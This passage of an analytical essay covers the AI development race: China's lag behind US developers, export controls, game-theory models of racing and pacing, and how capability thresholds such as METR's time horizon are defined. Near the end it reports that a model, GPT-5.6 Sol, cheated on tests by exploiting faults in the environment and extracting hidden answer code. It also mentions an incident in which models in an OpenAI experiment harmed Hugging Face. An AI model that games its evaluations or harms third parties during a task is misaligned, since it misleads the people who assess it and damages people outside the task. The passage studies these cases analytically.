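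Full automation might still break the pattern. Suppose two companies are seven weeks apart and research becomes ten times as fast once a company has automated it. In the seven weeks before its competitor also automates, the leader makes as much progress as used to take 70 weeks. Both companies then advance at the same speed, still seven weeks apart, but the gap in what their models can do is ten times as large as before.

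So fast progress alone doesn't make a lead permanent. The competitor is always seven weeks behind, and it will catch up if the leader runs out of improvements. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to use those weeks to do something the competitor can't undo, such as buying most of the available chips or sabotaging the competitor's systems.

AI companies now learn from their competitors' released models, published papers and former employees. A company that automated its research could keep its best model internal and employ fewer people who knew how the model worked, so competitors might learn less from it.

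Hardware would probably slow AI self-improvement. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* quotes Pichai as saying that Google's computing power today reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that the whole industry is short of it. A company that made a software breakthrough would still have to wait for chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* predicts that self-improvement will compress innovation from months to "literally seconds", which is hard to reconcile with training runs that take three months. Small changes to a model's software might come very quickly, but large new models are unlikely to.

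People also disagree about how close full automation is. Pichai says the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), while Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same month that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports both remarks, along with a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI in which most of the researchers interviewed expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. Brin may be describing the start of the process and Pichai its end. But a company that accepts Pichai's estimate has much less reason to rush now than one that expects recursive self-improvement next summer.

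### The fear that China will take the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a particularly strong version of the argument about China. *Against racing to AGI* quotes a passage in which he claims that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world will be at stake. His conclusion follows only if China is close behind, would keep going if American developers slowed down, would gain power from AI that others couldn't later take back, and would use that power worse than the United States would.

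"Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, and he refused to slow development because China would catch up. He has also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Amodei takes that danger seriously but shares much of Trump's view on China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and a policy paper by Anthropic says that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. He and Trump disagree mainly about whether the American lead is big enough for the US to slow down without losing it.

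Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, as ChinaTalk reports in its article on what a slowdown would do to Chinese AI. Epoch compares release dates, but American developers often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article therefore adds about two months to the American lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says only "several months or more", which is consistent with all of these figures.

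We can't tell from the size of the gap how it would change if American developers slowed down. Chinese developers might be about to overtake them, or might be keeping up only because they benefit from following. ChinaTalk considers the second closer to the truth and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data at lower prices a few months after American companies have paid full price for it, and use methods those companies have already shown to work.

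The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The remaining gap is close to the one Epoch observed, which lends the estimate some support, but evidence on distillation is scarce and other estimates vary a good deal.

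The same figures give a rough idea of how much of the lead a slowdown would take away. Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so if each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount to the lead, each adds a little over three months. American developers who agreed to train with half their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead. That is a large part of a seven-month lead, but they would still be ahead. ChinaTalk similarly expects that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, under limits on computing power or on automated research. If developers only delayed releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and the true gap might widen.

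The estimate is less reassuring about a long halt. Following American companies helps Chinese developers stay close behind, but they also do their own research, and if American companies stopped for long enough, Chinese developers would catch up and continue without them. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects to calling them fast followers at all, citing China's lead in electric cars, solar panels and other industries, and its government's record of moving capital quickly into anything it considers strategic. Success in those industries doesn't show that China could replace the chips it lacks, but it is a good reason not to assume that the government would do nothing in response to an American slowdown.

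Chinese developers may also find it harder to follow closely behind American ones, even if the Americans keep going. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Those defences work less well for programming, because customers can still see a model's edits and tests even when the company hides the model's reasoning. Chinese developers appear to have copied most in programming, where they are also closest to the frontier. Programming is also most of the work in AI research, so the seven-month average may overstate the American lead in the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

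The argument is popular partly because of who has promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the newly inaugurated president that "America Must Win the AI War". Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, made a similar claim in an essay against AI safety regulation. Their commercial interests are a reason to check the argument's premises carefully, but they don't show that it is false.

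Beijing described the proposals to slow down as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. He was replying to a proposal that asked for both cooperation with China and measures to hold it back. In the remarks TechRadar quotes, he objects to the confrontation but does not criticise caution. Rajan thinks China might see some merit in slowing down if the United States did so first. That is possible, but a foreign ministry statement is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

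### Export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei's answer to the China argument is to slow China down as well. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if only the United States slowed down. He suggested using export controls to build a lead, then using some of that lead to work on safety. If the United States were two years ahead, for instance, it might spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He added that the plan might prove futile.

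The lead Amodei now describes is much smaller than two years. If it is six to twelve months, a six-month delay would use up half or all of it. If every American developer postponed by six weeks, as Anthropic did, that would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. By that measure, Amodei is right to call the delay "very substantial".

His November proposals are meant to enlarge the margin. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to rented data centres abroad, protect model weights and trade secrets, and take stricter action against distillation. To do this, he asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence bill.

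The controls do seem to have contributed to the US lead in chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He attributed a significant part of this lead to export controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will together provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

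The gap between American and Chinese models is far smaller than the gap between American and Chinese chips. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, each of which better enforcement could in principle prevent. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components. Trump has been willing to sell China some advanced chips, and China has avoided buying them in order to build up its own industry. Tighter controls might therefore speed up China's development of its own chips, which would eventually make the controls useless.

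Restrictions on chip sales may also work too slowly for this purpose. If Google's computing power today reflects decisions from 2024, a Chinese company that is denied new chips this winter might not feel the full effect for a year or two. Cutting off rented chips and blocking distillation would take effect sooner, so these parts of Amodei's plan best fit his wish to slow down now.

Some safety measures require hardly any lead over competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. This is a strong argument against citing China as a reason to oppose testing and reporting rules. The estimate is less useful for judging pacing, which is meant to slow capabilities and would reduce the American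 lead more.

### The Manhattan Trap

These replies accept that the United States should try to stay ahead. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from the racers' own assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom introduced this term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*.

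If both governments believe this, the one that is behind has a powerful reason to sabotage or attack the other before it finishes, so the race could cause a war between great powers. Each also has a reason to cut short its safety work, which makes it more likely that neither will control the result. If one of them wins and keeps control, a small group of people will hold more power than any democracy has ever allowed its leaders. Winning the race could therefore deprive a country of the security and freedom it was trying to protect.

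Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would be better off if both held back, provided that each could verify what the other was doing. A supporter of the race can reply that such verification is missing, and that it is better to run these risks in first place than in second. That reply is good if the winner can probably control what it builds, but coming first is worth nothing if nobody can. The argument about China therefore depends on how hard alignment is, although its supporters rarely mention alignment.

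The trap is also weaker if superintelligence would be very useful but not decisive. A government that expected AI to improve its economy and weapons by a fair amount would have little reason to start a war over it, and less reason to race, because it could recover from coming second. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give a state a decisive advantage as a premise that needs its own defence. Even if the claim is true, someone still has to show that a seven-month lead would be enough.

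### Meta and Google

Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown but says each developer should slow down when safety requires it. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he thinks each company is responsible for its own technology. He says Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" and didn't ask anyone else to wait. He thinks companies have good reasons to delay a model for safety, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause.

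*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places Zuckerberg closer to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". The comparison is a little unfair to Zuckerberg, who also says that developers should devote most of their computing power to products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that Meta has committed to doing so. If other companies did the same, they would give up much of the race that worries Amodei without signing any agreement.

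Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers notice. A company will lose business if its agent books the wrong flights. Hugging Face, however, was not OpenAI's customer in the experiment that harmed it, and the model that did most of the damage was not for sale. Liability would cover some cases of this kind, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but says it isn't enough on its own, which seems right.

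Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, told Kantrowitz that the company is "so committed to being at the frontier" that its cloud business gives up revenue to free computing power for frontier research. He also said Google took longer than usual over Gemini 4 Argon to test the model and release it carefully. In September, while others were debating a slowdown, he drew attention to a company blog post about AI in medicine and weather forecasting. The post warns of "missed use", or failing to apply AI where it would help people, according to The Tribune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant’s AI efforts*.

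Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that being at the frontier is "priority zero", though he said Google would keep humans in charge of self-improvement because of concerns about losing control. He succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August. Hassabis, now its chair, is the most sympathetic to slowing down, and agreed with Amodei's call in September. He had earlier proposed a standards body within the US government to test frontier models, and wrote that people can solve the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the standards body proposal has no plan for what to do once a model turns out to be dangerous.

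In these statements, Google does not say that it would slow down if its competitors did. Pichai and Kavukcuoglu describe careful work at the frontier, which is possible with or without a shared limit.

### Measurement and conjecture

The best-supported premises are about the recent past. Public release dates and test scores show that the lead changes hands often and that Chinese models follow some months behind. The difference in chips is also fairly well established. How much Chinese developers benefit from the leaders' work is an informed estimate, and different assumptions about distillation could change it by several months.

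The premises that make speed urgent are conjecture. Nobody has yet observed a company that has fully automated its research, so nobody knows whether its lead would last. The claim that a few months' lead would bring decisive military power has been tested even less. Amodei's belief that a leading company does more to spread safety practices than to speed up its competitors is also conjecture, because nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic.

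Advocates of caution also rely on guesses, such as that tighter export controls would widen the gap in time, or that China would slow down if the United States did. Given the measured gap, American developers could delay for several weeks, and perhaps a few months, before Chinese developers would be likely to take the lead. A delay of several years would require an agreement with China or a much larger lead than the United States has now.

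## Why developers who prefer caution may still race

American developers could probably wait a few weeks without losing their lead to China, but each would still have to worry about the others. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when the people involved seem to want it.

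The earlier example of a six-week delay treated the rival's decision as a matter of chance. But the rival also makes a choice, and has to guess what everyone else will do. Game theory studies such situations mathematically, and researchers have applied it to AI races for more than a decade.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so a careful team that loses does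 not reduce it.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so the most capable team usually wins when µ is 10, but the winner depends almost entirely on risk-taking when µ is 0.1.

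In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

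With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Each of the five expects to win only one time in five, so its own recklessness rarely harms it and it has less reason to be careful. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

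### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The authors' most surprising result is about information. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

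A team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by skimping on safety. When all teams have full information, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with about that probability. If the second team's enmity towards the leader is *e*, it values letting the leader win at *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore let the leader win only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader has to accept a 70 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front.

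Teams that don't know the gap between them have less to gain from a small cut in safety, because it usually won't change who wins. If they know the gap is tiny, they also know that a small cut will decide the race. Cases where the gap is wide don't make up for this, because a team can't be more than completely safe.

The result has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also make the race safer when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team that takes big risks is unlikely to win against many others.

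Today's developers are uncomfortably close to the dangerous case because their leads are small and their test scores are public. But this is a poor argument for secrecy, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and have no agreement to check. If developers had agreed to hold back, the same information would help each of them see whether the others were doing so.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

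A smaller example shows how much the decision to race depends on how developers feel about losing. Suppose two developers each choose to be Cautious or Fast. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth *L*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If both choose the same, each has an even chance of winning, but Fast beats Cautious 80 per cent of the time. Disaster follows 5 per cent of the time if the winner was Cautious and 20 per cent if it was Fast.

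When *L* is 2, a fast developer facing a cautious one has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 from winning safely plus 0.2 × 0.95 × 2 from losing safely, or 6.78 in total. The same method gives the other payoffs.

| A developer's average payoff | *L* = 2 | *L* = 6 | *L* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 5.7 | 7.6 | 8.55 |
| Both fast | 4.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Fast against a cautious rival | 6.78 | 7.54 | 7.92 |
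| Cautious against a fast rival | 3.18 | 5.74 | 7.02 |

When losing is worth only 2, Fast is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore go fast and get 4.8 each, although they would get 5.7 each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When losing is worth 8, each does best to match the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Neither developer then has a reason to change alone if both are cautious or both are fast.

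The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a developer's payoff from losing the race exceeds about 5.8. Above 8.75, the developer would be cautious even against a fast rival. So two companies with the same technology and risks might race or wait depending on how much they mind the other winning.

Hassabis's answer suggests a stag hunt, because he was asked what he would do if everyone else had agreed to pause. Amodei's answer is less informative, since players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everybody waited. But neither answer is strong evidence, because a developer that planned to go fast would benefit from saying it was willing to wait if that persuaded a rival to wait.

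People who think losing the race would be a calamity, as Aschenbrenner does about losing to China, in effect give *L* a very low value. *Against racing to AGI* describes the resulting prisoner's dilemma between states but disputes it, arguing that people who accept it may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose to race or pause given the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence and their uncertainty about the technology. According to its subtitle, self-interest could push them towards a moratorium. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, invites readers to enter their own estimates of the risk, which seems right because the disagreement is mostly about which numbers to use.

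In a stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to be cautious. With *L* at 8, a developer gains 0.63 from caution if its rival is also cautious and loses 0.18 if it isn't, so caution is the better choice when the chance of a cautious rival is above about 22 per cent. With *L* at 6, the gain is only 0.06 and the loss is 0.66, so the chance must be above about 92 per cent, which is more confidence than most companies have in a competitor.

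Developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose *L* is 8 and one developer thinks a fast winner causes disaster only 10 per cent of the time. By its estimate, going fast against a cautious rival is worth 8.72 and waiting together is worth 8.55, so it always goes fast. The other developer still believes the risk is 20 per cent, but if it knows what its rival thinks, it will go fast too. A disagreement of ten percentage points is therefore enough to start a race that one side thinks is a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

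### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how companies could get out of such a situation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argue that a company is more likely to cooperate if:

- it trusts the others to cooperate;
- it expects to gain a lot when everyone cooperates;
- it would lose little by cooperating alone;
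- it would gain little by taking advantage of the others' caution;
- it would suffer if nobody cooperated.

Governments, courts and customers can change most of these. In the example with *L* at 2, a developer gains 1.08 by going fast against a cautious rival. A penalty for going fast slightly larger than this would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and one above 1.62 would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and the market already make them pay for much of the harm they cause.

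Companies can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than a self-regulation programme in the chemical industry. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose real sanctions.

Cooperation is also easier when companies expect to face the same choice many times. They can build trust early and retaliate against anyone who abuses it, which can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress could bring the race closer to a single decision. If developers expect full recursive self-improvement next summer, the threat of losing cooperation in later years won't restrain them much.

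They also admit that being first in AI may not be worth much, since latecomers in many industries have done better by learning from the leader. Chinese developers' success at following closely is some evidence for this. If coming second is fairly comfortable, much of the pressure to race goes away.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This gives some reason for worry, because someone is behind in almost every race. But participants in a laboratory game have no boards, regulators or safety teams, so the result is better evidence of a human tendency than of what a company would do.

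### Speed, safety and time

Much of the recent formal work replaces the single choice between Cautious and Fast with a more gradual one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, adding firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk. Beyond a certain number of firms, each firm races even though it expects artificial general intelligence to do it more harm than good.

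In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why racing can be rational even for a firm that prefers caution. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster but still invest billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may want regulation because rules that bind everyone relieve them of the pressure to cut corners, a motive that is neither pure public spirit nor a wish to shut out newcomers.

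The same model gives a more hopeful result when one firm goes first. If that firm commits to moving cautiously and its rivals believe it, they slow down somewhat too. This can't happen in a prisoner's dilemma with only two options, where the rival takes advantage of the cautious firm. I suspect real developers are closer to the model in which firms adjust their speed gradually, since they can shift a team or delay a training run by a month.

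In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the pacing debate with two firms that can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even if the firms pause, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

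Universal racing is an equilibrium unless the risk is high, and permanent pacing is an equilibrium unless the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. In one numerical example from this middle range, pacing together is worth about 16 per cent more to each firm than racing together if the firms start level. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival always races, slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off than racing, so it races.

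Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. Impatience makes pacing harder, and so does starting late. A leader already far ahead of safety research would have to pause for so long that it prefers to keep racing. Pacing is also demanding for the leader, which has to hold back while its rival catches up.

The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. According to the paper, pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. But developers who sincerely believe the danger is small will still race, even if they trust each other more.

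Hidden progress is another obstacle, because a firm that can keep its best model internal can break an agreement and build a lead before anyone notices. Suppose an agreement holds firms to the pace of safety research, which is half their full speed, and new models stay hidden for six months. A cheating firm would be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who could shorten the delay.

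Their July paper is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is a reckless type that would never stop. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. But it also reduces the downside of continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. When trust is moderate, Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring can initially destroy an agreement to stop together, and make stopping first worthwhile only once detection is fast enough. The September version seems closer to what developers are proposing, since they want to slow down and could speed up again, but the July result matters for anyone planning a complete halt.

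*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger a developer creates for others, and the contest itself. An agreement between rivals could reduce the pressure from the contest, but it would do little to slow a company that simply wants its money sooner.

### Promises that depend on a condition

Developers in a stag hunt could try to avoid a race by each promising to stop at some level of capability, X, if the others do. The promise can work only if they agree on what X means and can all tell when someone has reached it.

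OpenAI made a similar conditional promise in 2018. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The condition was vague enough that OpenAI could decide in good faith that a rival wasn't safety-conscious enough, or wasn't close, and the rival could honestly disagree. A company planning its strategy therefore couldn't have relied on the promise, even if OpenAI meant it sincerely.

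Askell and colleagues argue that an unclear agreement may leave no "bright line" between keeping it and breaking it. In the example with *L* at 6, caution is the better choice only if the rival is at least 92 per cent likely to be cautious. Suppose both developers intend to stop at X, but X is vague enough that each has a 10 per cent chance of honestly concluding that it hasn't got there yet. Neither can then be more than 90 per cent sure that the other will be cautious, so both go fast. With *L* at 8, the same vagueness would do no harm, because each needs to be only 22 per cent sure. A precise definition therefore helps most when cooperation is already fragile.

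Vague definitions also cause trouble after an agreement begins. A developer that retaliates at every suspicious sign will eventually punish an honest mistake and restart the race, but one that never retaliates invites cheating. Some forgiveness is useful, and developers can forgive more easily when they agree on what happened.

OpenAI now complains that it often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". It wants shared standards, though it accepts that interpreting them will always take some judgement. At present, as Rodriguez points out, each company sets its own standards, grades its own models and can change the standards whenever it likes. Some safety policies also let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them, which requires someone to establish what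 the rival is doing.

Developers also need to find out in time to respond when a rival reaches X. A clear definition is of limited use if the only evidence is a model that its developer keeps internal for six months. And even if everyone can see when X has been reached, X might be the wrong capability to track, in which case keeping their promises would make developers no safer.

### What the models leave out

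These models show how a race could happen among people who don't want one, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will. The payoffs in my example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The real payoffs would also change during the race as models became more capable and governments passed laws, so two companies could begin in a stag hunt and end in a prisoner's dilemma.

Most of the examples have two players, but at least five or six companies matter at the frontier. If one fast developer is enough to spoil the benefits of caution, each developer has to trust all the others. To be 92 per cent sure that four rivals will all be cautious, a developer must be about 98 per cent sure of each, assuming their decisions are independent. Those decisions are probably not independent, because companies watch and imitate one another, so one company's caution might lead several others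 to be cautious too.

The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker that knows what it is doing, but researchers, executives and investors in the same company can want different things. A company can also break an agreement without deciding to. If its teams communicated as poorly as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face incident, it could pass X before anyone with the authority to stop knew.

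## What makes a capability definition precise

In an earlier example, two companies agreed to wait once a model completed half of a fixed set of break-in tasks on a test network, using specified tools and computing time. Two testers could run that test honestly on the same model and still disagree about whether the companies had to start waiting.

### The parts of a definition

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a benchmark score as a function of four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory during a test. The post guesses that small changes to each input would reorder the top five models on most benchmarks.

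A definition used as a limit needs more parts than a score does, because somebody has to act on the result. It should fix:

- the ability, such as breaking into a network as opposed to explaining how others do it;
- the set of tasks;
- the elicitation, including the harness, the computing time and the number of attempts;
- the scoring rule, including what happens when the model cheats;
- the reliability, or how often the model has to succeed;
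- the human comparison, if there is one, including which people and what tools they had;
- the treatment of uncertainty, which decides what to do about a close result.

Suppose the break-in agreement lists 20 tasks, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each one on any given attempt. One tester allows a single attempt per task and expects the model to complete two. Another allows ten attempts and counts a task as complete if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so this tester expects the model to complete 13 tasks. Because the agreement's limit is ten, the first tester reports that the model is well below it, while the second reports that the wait has begun.

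How reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability depends on what the definition is for. If the concern is misuse, one success in ten attempts is probably the better threshold, because an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs to succeed only once. A hospital that wanted a model to check prescriptions would prefer the opposite rule, requiring ten successes out of ten.

The testers could agree on one attempt per task and still argue about a close result. A model that completes nine of the 20 tasks scores 45 per cent, but with so few tasks its true success rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 66 per cent. The developer will say that the model scored below the 50 per cent threshold, and a regulator might answer that the developer hasn't shown the true rate to be below 50. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language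 models and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Elicitation can greatly change a result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and found that it had even odds of completing tasks that take a person somewhere between eight minutes and an hour. Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week when it uses its reasoning. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the written reasoning doesn't account for the whole gap, but a definition that doesn't mention it allows a wide range of results.

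### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) corrects the common misreading that the horizon is how long the model can keep working. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in a few minutes.

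To find the horizon, researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and measure how long experts take to do them. They then record how often the model succeeds at each task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the experts' time strongly predicts a model's success, and that models almost always complete the shortest tasks. The researchers therefore fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

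The steepness of the curve depends on the data, but suppose for simplicity that the odds of success on a task of length *t* are *h*/*t*, where *h* is the horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon then has even odds on eight-hour tasks and odds of four to one, or 80 per cent, on two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. A headline about "eight-hour tasks" therefore means little without the success rate.

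In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later took part in the Hugging Face attack. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

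| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

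Each way of scoring the cheating attempts can be defended. Counting them as failures is accurate because the model didn't solve the task, though Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes can be justified because finding a fault in a test environment is also a capability, and one that is hard to dismiss after the Hugging Face incident. Discarding them avoids this argument but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

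A few long tasks can move the estimate so much because there are so few of them. Testers need many tasks that a model fails in order to locate the point where it starts to fail, but only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest.

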